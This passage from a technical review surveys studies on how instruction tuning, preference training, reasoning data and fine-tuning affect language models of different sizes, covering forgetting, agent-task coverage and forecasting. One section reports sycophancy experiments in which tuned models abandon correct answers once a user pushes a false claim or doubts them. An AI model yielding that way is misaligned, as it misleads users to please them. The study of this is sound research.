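Tuning still makes some small models worse at certain tasks. *UrBLiMP* (2025) tested four sizes of Gemma 3 on Urdu grammar. The base versions with 1 billion, 4 billion and 12 billion parameters did significantly better than the tuned ones, but the study reports no such difference at 27 billion. Judging grammar is close to what a base model learns in pretraining, and the tuning data may have contained little Urdu. The pattern resembles the one Anthropic found in 2022, although the largest model may also have had a loss that the test did not detect.

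### What "base" means for these models

Qwen3's base models were already trained on instruction data, which can make the measured gain from tuning smaller. The developers used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens of pretraining text, including textbooks, code, questions with answers, and instructions. If 1% of one trillion synthetic tokens were instructions, Qwen3's pretraining would have included about 40 times as much instruction text as FLAN's entire tuning run.

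Small models also get far more pretraining than they used to. Every Qwen3 model trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, which is at least 50,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest. FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 15 per parameter. So a small base model from 2025 is a very different starting point for tuning from one of similar size in 2021.

Instruction-like text in pretraining data can raise base scores substantially. In Qwen's tests, the base version of Qwen3 0.6B solved 59.6% of the GSM8K problems, while that of Gemma 3 1B solved 2.2%. If tuning brought both to 65%, Qwen would gain about 5 points and Gemma about 63, but neither gain would be good evidence about the effect of model size. The instruction-like text may explain some of the difference in base scores, but the two families' pretraining also differed in other ways.

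### Giving both versions the same further training

Training the base and tuned versions on the same tasks before comparing them can reduce the effect of prompts and answer formats. Rastogi (2026) did this with five sizes of Qwen3 in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*. The models chose among fixed options, for example to say whether a passage answers a question or what a review is mainly about.

Rastogi added a small classifier to each model to choose answers, instead of having the model write them. The classifier, which has about half a million parameters in the smallest model, compares the model's internal representation of the question with that of each option and picks the most similar option. Training used 15 public datasets and adjusted both the classifier and small additions, called adapters, in every layer of the language model. The table shows accuracy for the base and post-trained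 versions, in that order, on those datasets and on five others kept for testing.

| Parameters | 15 training datasets | 5 held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 81.7 → 82.0 | 77.7 → 78.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 84.3 → 84.3 | 82.7 → 83.1 |
| 4 billion | 85.9 → 85.9 | 89.2 → 88.9 |
| 8 billion | 85.9 → 85.8 | 88.5 → 89.8 |
| 14 billion | 86.4 → 86.6 | 90.9 → 90.8 |

Post-training made almost no difference at any size. The only gap above one point was at 8 billion parameters on the held-out datasets, and the two runs there used different learning rates. Going from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters added 11 points on the same datasets.

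For this kind of task, the base models seem to have contained nearly everything the post-trained ones could use. The small post-trained models also show no lasting damage. But the adapters changed the language models, so the classifier did not rely only on what the models already contained. Many of the 15 datasets resemble FLAN's, and training on them may have given the base models much of the benefit of instruction tuning or repaired losses in the post-trained ones. The tasks also only required choosing from a list, so they did not test long reasoning or writing.

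In the same study, how answers were read from the model mattered much more than post-training. Rastogi trained another version of the 0.6-billion-parameter model to answer with option letters. On Belebele, a reading test, this version scored 76.1% when the options were labeled with capital letters and 59.3% when symbols replaced the letters at test time.

### Resistance to false claims

A model that answers a neutral question correctly may still switch to a wrong answer when a user suggests it. This is called sycophancy. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 open models with 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters, including 23 pairs of base and tuned models. Each question had one true and one false option, and the researchers kept only cases where the model favored the true one before any pressure from a user.

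The team measured that preference as a truth margin:

S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

A margin of 1 means that the model assigns the true answer about 2.7 times the probability of the false one. The prompts then added a claim for the false answer, and the model's answer flipped if the claim pushed the margin below zero. A model can therefore keep its answer because it started with a large margin or because the claim moved the margin only a little. Claims attributed to experts flipped the answer most often, in 55% of cases, while claims from users who said they were very unsure flipped it in 17%.

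For each model, De Marez and colleagues took the flip rate under the most effective kind of claim. Tuning lowered this rate in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3 14B. Among pairs below 7 billion parameters, the median increase was 42 percentage points, compared with a median reduction of 9.

Flip rates fell clearly with size among tuned models but hardly changed among base models. Base models still gained something from size. In 81% of matched cases, the larger base model favoured the truth more strongly after the false claim than the smallest model in its family did. But claims also moved larger base models slightly further, so the extra margin prevented fewer flips than one might expect. Larger tuned models had bigger margins and moved less.

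The team attributes most of tuning's benefit to the larger margin. After adjusting for the tuned models' wider overall spread of scores, they found no reliable difference in how far a claim moved base and tuned models, though it seemed to move the smallest tuned models more. The paired comparison used only 87 different questions, so the exact model size at which tuning starts to help is uncertain.

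Yao and colleagues measured something similar, which they call firmness, meaning how far the model's own answer leads the alternative. Their main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but they also tested larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion. Post-training made answers considerably firmer at every size, while size alone added little firmness to the base models. With ordinary prompts, the typical lead was 5.0 for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 for the base Llama 3.1 70B.

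The two studies are compatible, because the cases in which De Marez and colleagues found that tuning mostly hurt were below 7 billion parameters, and Yao and colleagues tested no models that small. Above that size, both found that tuning made models less likely to change their answers. This does not necessarily make them more accurate, since they resist valid corrections as well as false claims.

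One benefit of tuning did depend on size in Yao's larger tests. When the claim came from a stranger described as almost always wrong, the tuned Qwen2.5 7B gave it about as much weight as a bare mention of the option. The tuned versions with 14 billion parameters or more gave the claim much less weight. None of the base models clearly adjusted for the warning.

Tuned models did worse when the user objected after they had answered. If the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept correct answers, but every tuned model gave them up more often than its base did. When the user proposed a particular wrong answer, the tuned models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases, whereas the same sentence placed before the question had changed 12% to 52% of their answers. Yao and colleagues ran this conversation test only on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models,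 so it is unknown whether larger models resist better.

### Forecasts of growth that stops

Post-training can also do more harm to a larger model. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B and 405B the first 60 daily case numbers from each of 100 simulated epidemics and had them continue the series. All 60 days fell in the period of rapid growth. In the simulation, a public-health measure then reduced transmission, so cases peaked and fell. They also used 100 series with steady linear growth and no crash.

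Each model wrote ten continuations, which together formed a forecast. The researchers scored it with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the true value and F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or lower. The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. If all ten continuations give the same number, the score is that number's distance from y, so the penalty for an overestimate has no upper limit.

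The table shows median scores for forecasts 210 steps ahead, and how often tuning made the error at least ten times larger.

| Series and model | Base | Tuned | Error at least 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| Epidemic, 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |
| Linear, 70 billion | 5.3 | 6.4 | 0% |
| Linear, 405 billion | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0% |

On the epidemics, the larger base model did worse than the smaller one, and tuning harmed it more. At 70 billion parameters, tuning made the typical forecast only slightly worse, although a large minority became far worse. At 405 billion, the typical error grew about 34-fold. On the linear series, tuning made forecasts slightly worse at 70 billion parameters and no worse at 405 billion. The harm therefore seems specific to series in which rapid growth later stops.

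The huge ratios exaggerate the difference between the models, because errors in a growth rate compound. If one forecast grows 5% faster per step than another, it will be about twice as high after 16 steps and 28,000 times as high after 210. In the 16-step forecasts, tuning did not make the error ten times larger for any epidemic at either model size.

The choice of score can also determine whether more capable models appear to do better. In a separate test of forecasts about a strategy game, Merrill and colleagues compared about 28 models from several companies. The more capable models did worse at long range by CRPS, but better at predicting whether a value would pass a given threshold. CRPS, unlike a yes-or-no threshold question, puts no limit on the penalty for overshooting.

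The Llama comparison covers only two sizes and doesn't separate the stages of Meta's post-training. It also gave the tuned models only a list of numbers, without instructions or the chat formatting used in their tuning. Merrill and colleagues chose this format because base models can't reliably follow instructions about how to present a forecast. It allows a fair comparison of the two versions as number predictors, but a user who asked the tuned model for a forecast in conversation might get a different result.

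## Training for reasoning and agent tasks at different sizes

Much of today's post-training teaches models to reason at length before answering and to act as agents, working through a task in steps by calling tools and reading the results. The experiments of 2021 and 2022 hardly tested these abilities. On agent tasks, the effect of tuning still depends on model size, but in nearly the opposite way to FLAN. When allowed many attempts, tuned small models usually solved more tasks than their base models, while tuned large models usually solved fewer.

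### Agent tasks: coverage and consistency

Oh and colleagues compared 14 pairs of base and tuned models from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families, with 3 billion to 35 billion parameters. They used 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), 500 from WebShop and 770 from ACEBench, another test of tool use. Every model made 128 attempts at each task. Unlike Munjal and colleagues, they sampled base and tuned models at the same temperature.

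The results depend on the difference between coverage and consistency. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, then over k attempts

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

consistency = p^k

Coverage is pass@k, and consistency is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Suppose a base model has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while its tuned version always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others. With one attempt, the tuned model solves twice as many tasks on average. With ten attempts, the base model's coverage rises to 97% and the tuned model's stays at 60%. The tuned model's consistency over ten attempts is also 60%, while the base model's is close to zero.

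Tuning improved single-attempt scores at every size. Oh and colleagues list these scores for eight of the pairs, and the tuned model did better in all eight on all three benchmarks. On WebShop, for example, tuning raised Gemma-4's score from 0.9% to 32.4% at about 4 billion parameters and from 18.2% to 40.3% at 31 billion.

Coverage rose in some cases and fell in others after tuning. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each family's smallest and largest models solved at least once in 128 attempts, before and after tuning.

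| Model | BFCL | WebShop | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 3B | 24.0 → 61.5 | 32.6 → 68.8 | 85.7 → 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.0 → 36.5 | 7.6 → 13.2 | 80.0 → 69.4 |
| Gemma-4 4B | 27.0 → 38.5 | 48.6 → 65.2 | 85.6 → 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.5 → 84.5 | 71.6 → 70.6 | 94.0 → 87.7 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 59.0 → 65.0 | 78.8 → 73.0 | 93.9 → 93.2 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 90.5 → 83.5 | 87.6 → 56.0 | 94.2 → 91.4 |
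| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0 → 64.0 | 83.8 → 61.8 | 94.4 → 87.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 87.0 → 86.5 | 84.4 → 74.6 | 95.1 → 94.9 |

On average, coverage rose by about 12 points in the four smallest models and fell by about 7 in the four largest. Oh and colleagues think post-training mainly gave the small models basic skills, such as writing a tool call in the correct form. Format was a large obstacle on BFCL. Without the special prompt and lenient parsing that they gave base models, six of the eight they checked solved no BFCL tasks.

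The effect of tuning also depended on the benchmark. On ACEBench, where the small base models already solved at least 80% of the tasks, coverage fell by about 3 points on average at both ends of the size range. With the same tuning, Gemma-4 12B gained 27 points on BFCL and lost 23 on WebShop.

The base model's starting coverage predicts these changes well. Of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the base model solved fewer than half of the tasks in eight, and tuning increased coverage in all eight. The base model solved more than three quarters of the tasks in 24 combinations, and tuning reduced coverage in 21 of those, sometimes only slightly. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a high score has more room to fall than to rise. But the pattern also suggests that small models gained largely because they could solve so few of these tasks beforehand.

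### What large models lose

On WebShop, the base version of Gemma-4 31B solved 88% of the tasks in some attempts but not others, and none every time. The tuned version solved 26% every time and 30% some of the time, and never solved the other 44%. It needed fewer attempts on the tasks it could solve, but the base model overtook it after only about three attempts per task. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-4, the base model had not caught up after 128 attempts per task.

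Tuned models may be able to solve some of the tasks they failed on every attempt. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Such rare successes are useful only if there is a way to identify them.

To summarize how much less a tuned model benefits from extra attempts, Oh and colleagues define a "sharpening tax":

S(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k) / [(K − 1)(1 − pass@1)]

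tax = S_base(K) − S_tuned(K)

The sum runs over k from 1 to K − 1. S is high when a model succeeds at many of the tasks it first failed, but only after many attempts. It is zero when further attempts add no successes. With 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations.

A positive tax doesn't necessarily mean the tuned model solves fewer tasks. In the example with 30% and 60%, S over ten attempts is about 0.32 for the base model and zero for the tuned one. It would still be zero for a tuned model that always solved 99% of the tasks, so the tax would be the same. Gemma-4 12B had a positive tax on BFCL even though tuning raised its coverage from 47% to 74%. Coverage is therefore a better measure of what a model has lost through tuning.

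The comparison is also limited because the developers of these released models have not fully disclosed how they trained them, and because the largest Qwen3.5 is a sparse model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. Oh and colleagues turned off thinking mode in the tuned models. When they turned it on for two of the largest models, accuracy and coverage improved, but the base models still caught up after many attempts.

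In a controlled experiment, the same team showed that reinforcement learning alone can reduce coverage. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its single-attempt success rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, while coverage with 128 attempts fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. The team then made sampling during training more random on puzzles the model usually failed and less random on those it usually solved. With this change, single-attempt success reached 61.1% and coverage was 69.7%. The figures are averages of five runs that varied widely, and the team tested only one model size. Still, the results suggest that much of the lost coverage depends on how developers train the model.

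### Training methods that change rank with size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* tested several methods on Qwen2.5 models that had already been post-trained, so it measured the effect of additional training. The training problems came from GSM8K, and the next table gives accuracy on its test problems. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log probability per token, without comparing it to the starting model's. The reinforcement learning method samples four answers to each problem and rewards those that do better than the others.

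| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised training | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

Supervised training was the best of the three methods tested at 3 billion parameters and the worst at 7 billion, while SimPO went from worst to best. The paper attributes the reversal to model size. However, the 7-billion-parameter model was trained with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, while the main runs on smaller models changed every parameter.

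At 3 billion parameters, LoRA gave almost the same scores as full training, so LoRA alone probably didn't cause the reversal. But there was no full training at 7 billion for comparison. LoRA and full training used the same learning rate, although LoRA often needs a higher one, which may have held back supervised training at 7 billion.

Much of the reversal depends on the grading program. These scores come from a strict one that required a particular answer format. With a more flexible program, SimPO scored 81.0% at 7 billion parameters, barely above supervised training at 80.3% and below DPO at 85.0%.

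The difference was far greater at 3 billion parameters. Before the extra training, the model scored 10.7% with the strict grader and 62.9% with the flexible one. Supervised training raised the strict score by almost 8 points but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%. DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score further, to 42.9% and 40.6%. By the flexible grader's measure, all three methods made the model considerably worse at the problems it had trained on. The paper doesn't list flexible scores from before training for the other sizes, so it doesn't show whether this harm was specific to a small model.

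Other abilities showed little sign of damage. At 1.5 billion parameters, the average score on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande changed by less than 0.3 points with every method in the table. At 7 billion, the largest change was a loss of 0.56 points, with SimPO. Small models can therefore undergo some kinds of post-training without the broad benchmark losses that Anthropic saw, though this training was short and the models had already been tuned to follow instructions.

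### Long reasoning examples and small models

Clearer evidence of harm comes from training on long reasoning, in which a model tries several approaches, checks its work and sometimes starts again. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 3 billion parameters on such examples. In some settings, models trained on 8,000 examples lost up to 75% of their original performance, which would take a score of 40 down to 10. More data did not always reverse the loss, and even after 220,000 examples, some of the smallest models performed no better than they had before training.

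Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, compared training on long and short solutions across a much wider range of model sizes. They fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models on solutions to up to 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote the long solutions, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short ones. In a second comparison, the solutions came from a Qwen2.5 model with either 3 billion or 72 billion parameters. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

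| Student | Short solutions | Long solutions | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
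| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 57.6 |

In both families, training on short solutions worked better for models of up to 3 billion parameters, and training on long ones worked better from 7 or 8 billion upwards. Li and colleagues compare the two kinds of training but give no scores from before fine-tuning, so long solutions may have helped the small models less than short ones did, or may have made them worse, as happened to the small models in Luo and colleagues' study.

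The advantage of long solutions in the largest Qwen model is less certain than the 13.7-point difference suggests. Most of that difference came from nine extra correct answers on each of two small tests, AIME and AMC, which have only 30 and 40 problems. On MATH, another of the five tests, long solutions added 2.4 points. The disadvantage for small models is better supported because it also appears on the larger tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained on long solutions scored 10.7 points lower on MATH and 7.9 points lower on GSM8K.

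The teacher's size had a weaker effect. The large teacher was worse for the two smallest Qwen models and the smallest Llama, and better for the rest. With teachers from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, the differences for small students were mostly under 2 points and varied in direction.

Li and colleagues suggest that small models have too little capacity to absorb complex reasoning, but one of their results is evidence against a fixed limit. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of one part long solutions to four parts short ones, it averaged 45.9, better than with either kind alone. The model could evidently learn something from long solutions in the right proportion.

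Long solutions may also have taught small models a style they could not use well. Training most changed the probability of words like "wait" and "but", which mark a change of direction. The 3-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 3,385 tokens after training on long solutions, 576 after short ones, and 1,249 after the mixture. In one case, the model kept repeating the same reasoning and never stopped.

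Knowledge of the subject seems to matter too. Training on long solutions hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics much less than the general model of the same size. The harm was generally greater when training started from base models, so earlier instruction tuning may better prepare small models for this kind of data.

Reasoning data can also damage somewhat larger models in ways that mathematics tests would not detect. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) examined models with 5 billion and 9 billion parameters that combine standard attention with layers that need less computation. After fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, both became worse at finding a fact placed in a very long text. Ordinary instruction tuning largely preserved this ability and often improved it. On one test with texts of 256,000 tokens, instruction tuning raised the smaller model's score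 from 75.2 to 83.8 and the larger one's from 52.0 to 86.8. The proposed explanation is that each step in a reasoning example depends mostly on the steps just before it, so training strengthens short-range connections at the expense of long-range ones. Because reasoning data harmed both models, the result is evidence about the type of data rather than the effect of scale.

### Learning from a teacher or from rewards

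Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason, without a teacher's solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek compared this approach with distillation in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a large reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Distilling R1 into the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, by training it on R1's answers, worked better than applying reinforcement learning to it directly.

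*DeepSeek-R1* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model that learned long reasoning through distillation from R1 also did much better than QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model more than twice its size. This fits the results of Li and colleagues, in which long solutions began to help well below 14 billion parameters. But DeepSeek directly compared distillation with reinforcement learning at only one model size, so the comparison doesn't show whether smaller models depend more on a teacher.

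The GSM8K experiments offer a little evidence on that question. At 0.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning added 12.9 points, slightly less than supervised training on correct solutions. At 1.5 billion, it added 26.8 points and was the best method. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* suggests that the larger model produced enough correct answers to learn from them.

A calculation by Oh and colleagues shows why this matters. If a model solves a problem with probability q and makes n independent attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures, which this kind of training needs, is

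J = 1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

With four attempts, J is 19% when q is 5% and 88% when q is 50%. A small model that rarely solves the training problems therefore has little to learn from, whereas a teacher can supply a correct solution every time. J falls to 19% again when q reaches 95%, so a strong model also learns little from problems it already solves. Easier problems can make reinforcement learning more useful for a small model, and harder ones can do the same for a large model.

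## Forgetting and training settings: why small models may be easier to damage

When fine-tuning lowers a small model's scores, the model may have forgotten earlier abilities, or the experimenters may have used training settings that suit larger models. Either could make the gain from tuning appear to depend on size. Researchers have measured forgetting at many model sizes, with conflicting results, but have done less to test whether the training settings are responsible.

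### Conflicting results on model size

Anthropic's researchers based their view that large models resist forgetting partly on experiments at Google. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) compared pretrained transformers and ResNets, a type of network for recognizing images, with networks that started from random parameters. The large pretrained networks resisted forgetting much better, and according to the paper's abstract, this resistance grew steadily with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

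*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes a possible reason, which is that a model's internal representations become more orthogonal as it grows. A change along one direction does not affect directions orthogonal to it. If a large model stores different abilities in nearly orthogonal directions, learning a new task should disturb its existing abilities less.

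However, *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that earlier experiments found the benefit of size only in pretrained networks, and that longer training could remove it.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend. They took four BLOOMZ models, which had already had instruction tuning, and trained them on five new writing tasks in a row, such as simplifying a text and composing a headline. After each task they tested the models on MMLU, six reasoning tests and RACE, a reading-comprehension exam. For each test, they measured forgetting as

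FG = average over the five stages of (R_0 − R_m) / R_0

where R_0 is the score before any new training and R_m the score after the m-th task. The table shows scores before the first task and after the last, followed by FG.

| Parameters | MMLU | FG | Reasoning | FG | Reading | FG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 | 9.5% | 47.4 → 42.0 | 6.7% | 36.8 → 27.3 | 18.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 → 24.5 | 10.7% | 48.3 → 45.0 | 6.5% | 42.7 → 30.1 | 24.3% |
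| 3 billion | 30.0 → 24.3 | 14.6% | 56.2 → 47.0 | 11.1% | 48.3 → 31.4 | 27.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 18.4% | 59.2 → 49.2 | 13.6% | 48.8 → 33.1 | 26.8% |

By this measure, the largest model forgot about twice as much as the smallest on MMLU and on reasoning. But all four models finished close to 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. The largest started 8 points above that level and the smallest only 2, so the smallest model's score had very little room to fall.

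On the reading test, whether forgetting rises or falls with model size depends on the measure. Guessing again scores about 25%. The smallest model fell from 11.8 points above chance to 2.3, losing 81% of its advantage over guessing. The largest fell from 23.8 points above chance to 8.1, losing 66%. The largest model therefore lost more points and a larger share of its original score, but a smaller share of its advantage over guessing.

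Luo and colleagues also tested the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, the model from which BLOOMZ was made by instruction tuning. Its reading score fell from 38.3 to 31.6. Its FG was 12.0%, less than half of BLOOMZ's 26.8%. Both models have the same number of parameters, so a higher starting score can raise FG even when size stays the same. Instruction tuning had put BLOOMZ 10.5 points ahead in reading, and the new training reduced that lead to 1.5.

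The results from Google and from Luo and colleagues can therefore both be true. A large model can lose more ability than a small one and still have more left. On the reasoning tests, the largest BLOOMZ finished at 49.2, higher than the smallest had started. Luo and colleagues' study also covers only one order of tasks and no model above 7.1 billion parameters.

Earlier training mattered at least as much as size in these experiments. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, had an FG of 18.1% on MMLU, compared with 34.6% for LLaMA, although their initial scores were within about two points of each other. LLaMA's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7 to 26.8 after training on the new tasks alone, but only to 30 when the team added 10,000 general instructions.

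Two later studies did not find that large models generally forget less. In *RL's Razor* (2025), larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size, supervised training that reached high accuracy on science questions substantially weakened earlier abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) grouped models from several families into small, medium and large, and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities. The clearest exception was citing sources, where small models lost more. Pooling families could hide a trend within one of them, but the result suggests that training data and methods matter more than size.

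### A scaling law for forgetting

Researchers at Apple did find a regular effect of size by measuring forgetting as a rise in loss on ordinary text. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, using 100 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned each on text from 12 sources, including scientific papers, emails and code, and took the version that best predicted new text from the same source. Their law for the loss on pretraining text is

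L_after = L_before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of unique fine-tuning tokens, and p is the share of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each source.

For code from GitHub, A is 85, B is 1,512, α is 0.61, β is 0.33 and E is 0.05. With 30 million fine-tuning tokens and no pretraining text, the formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.62 for the smallest model and 0.12 for the largest. With 1% pretraining text, the rises are about 0.15 and 0.06, so the gap between the two models shrinks from about 0.50 to 0.09.

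The effect of model size varied with the source. The exponent α was 0.32 for web pages and 0.81 for old books. Leaving aside the constant E, a model with ten times as many parameters would therefore have about half as much forgetting from web pages and less than a sixth as much from old books.

However, the smaller models also trained at higher learning rates. Bethune and colleagues set each fine-tuning rate to one thirtieth of the model's highest pretraining rate, which gave 0.000033 for the three smallest models and 0.00001 for the two largest. Some of the benefit attributed to size in the law may therefore come from the lower learning rate. A version of the law fitted only to the three smallest models, which shared a learning rate, predicted the larger models' loss with an average error of 0.83%. The learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, though forgetting is only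 a small part of the loss that the law predicts.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports a similar trend in the Pythia family. Forgetting, measured as the rise in loss, fell from a peak of 3.1 nats in the 160-million-parameter model to 0.10 nats in the 12-billion-parameter model. A rise of 3.1 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 22, while a rise of 0.10 lowers it by about a tenth. The paper instead attributes the difference to the amount of fine-tuning per parameter. The large models were fine-tuned on few tokens for their size, and they forgot more when fine-tuned on more tokens.

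FLAN's size comparison had the same imbalance. Every model trained on about 246 million tokens, which is 0.6 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, 0.03 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.002 for the largest. On this account, Google trained its small models much more heavily than its large ones.

However, training on many tokens per parameter doesn't always lower average scores. The smallest BLOOMZ model trained on about 6.6 tokens per parameter, roughly 11 times as many as the smallest FLAN model. Its average score still rose, but its low starting scores could have hidden some forgetting.

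### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

Developers now pretrain small models far more for their size than large ones, because a well-trained small model is cheap to run. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that this extra pretraining can make later training more damaging.

Researchers took copies of OLMo-1B, a model of about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each on the preferred replies in Anthropic's preference data. For each copy, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one that gave the best answers to instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as pretraining went on. After fine-tuning, the copy with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did up to 3% worse at following instructions, and about 2% worse on ARC, than the copy with 2.3 trillion. Overall,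 it performed about as well as a copy with 1.5 trillion.

The saved copies came from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To remove the learning-rate difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, letting the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed strength to the parameters. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer.

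More pretraining improves the base model, but it also increases the damage from a later change of a given size. The improvement is larger at first, but the damage can eventually exceed it. When the change is bigger, this happens after less pretraining.

The team's mathematical explanation uses a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Adding noise to the parameters after the network has learned feature n, instead of just before, changes the loss by at least

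(2dγ² − σ_n) × σ_n

where d is the width of the network, γ is the strength of the noise and σ_n is the strength of the feature. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. For a feature of strength 2 the expression is −3, so learning it can still pay off. For a feature of strength 0.2 it is +0.06, so the noisy network is certain to be worse for having learned it. Late in pretraining only weak features remain, and each adds another direction in which noise can do harm while contributing little itself.

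A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage, but the model then learns less of the new task. In the controlled experiments, choosing the best learning rate for the new task did not always prevent the decline. After fine-tuning on mathematics or code, for instance, the models' predictions of ordinary text eventually got worse as pretraining lengthened.

Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. This doesn't rule out a decline in larger models, because the 7-billion-parameter model had only about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would have needed more than 17 trillion tokens before it began to decline.

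These results conflict with Google's finding that more pretraining data made networks more resistant to forgetting. Pretraining may first protect a network and later make it fragile. Even the shortest run for the 30-million-parameter model used over 130 tokens per parameter, so the experiments would have missed an early benefit.

Overtraining is an unlikely cause of FLAN's losses, since its 8-billion-parameter model was pretrained on only about 15 tokens per parameter. It is a more plausible cause of the losses in Anthropic's smallest models. All of Anthropic's models were trained on 400 billion tokens, which is about 31,000 tokens per parameter for the 13-million-parameter model but only about 150 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

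Small models from 2025 are pretrained well past the point at which OLMo-1B declined. Qwen3 0.6B had at least 50,000 tokens per parameter, yet its post-trained version showed no lasting damage in Rastogi's experiment. Testing whether less pretraining would have made the tuned model better would require a comparison with a copy pretrained on fewer tokens, and the Qwen team has not published such a comparison.

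### Settings carried from one size to another

A model's sensitivity also affects which training settings suit it. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) moved from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to the SmolLM2 family, with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion. They had to choose new settings for every method they compared, because the best settings could be very different for the smaller models.

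The paper's own method extends DPO by using ratings that show how much better the preferred answer is. A setting called β₁ controls how much the ratings influence training, with smaller values giving them more influence. The best value was 0.1 for Zephyr-7B and 0.005 for the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, a twentyfold difference.

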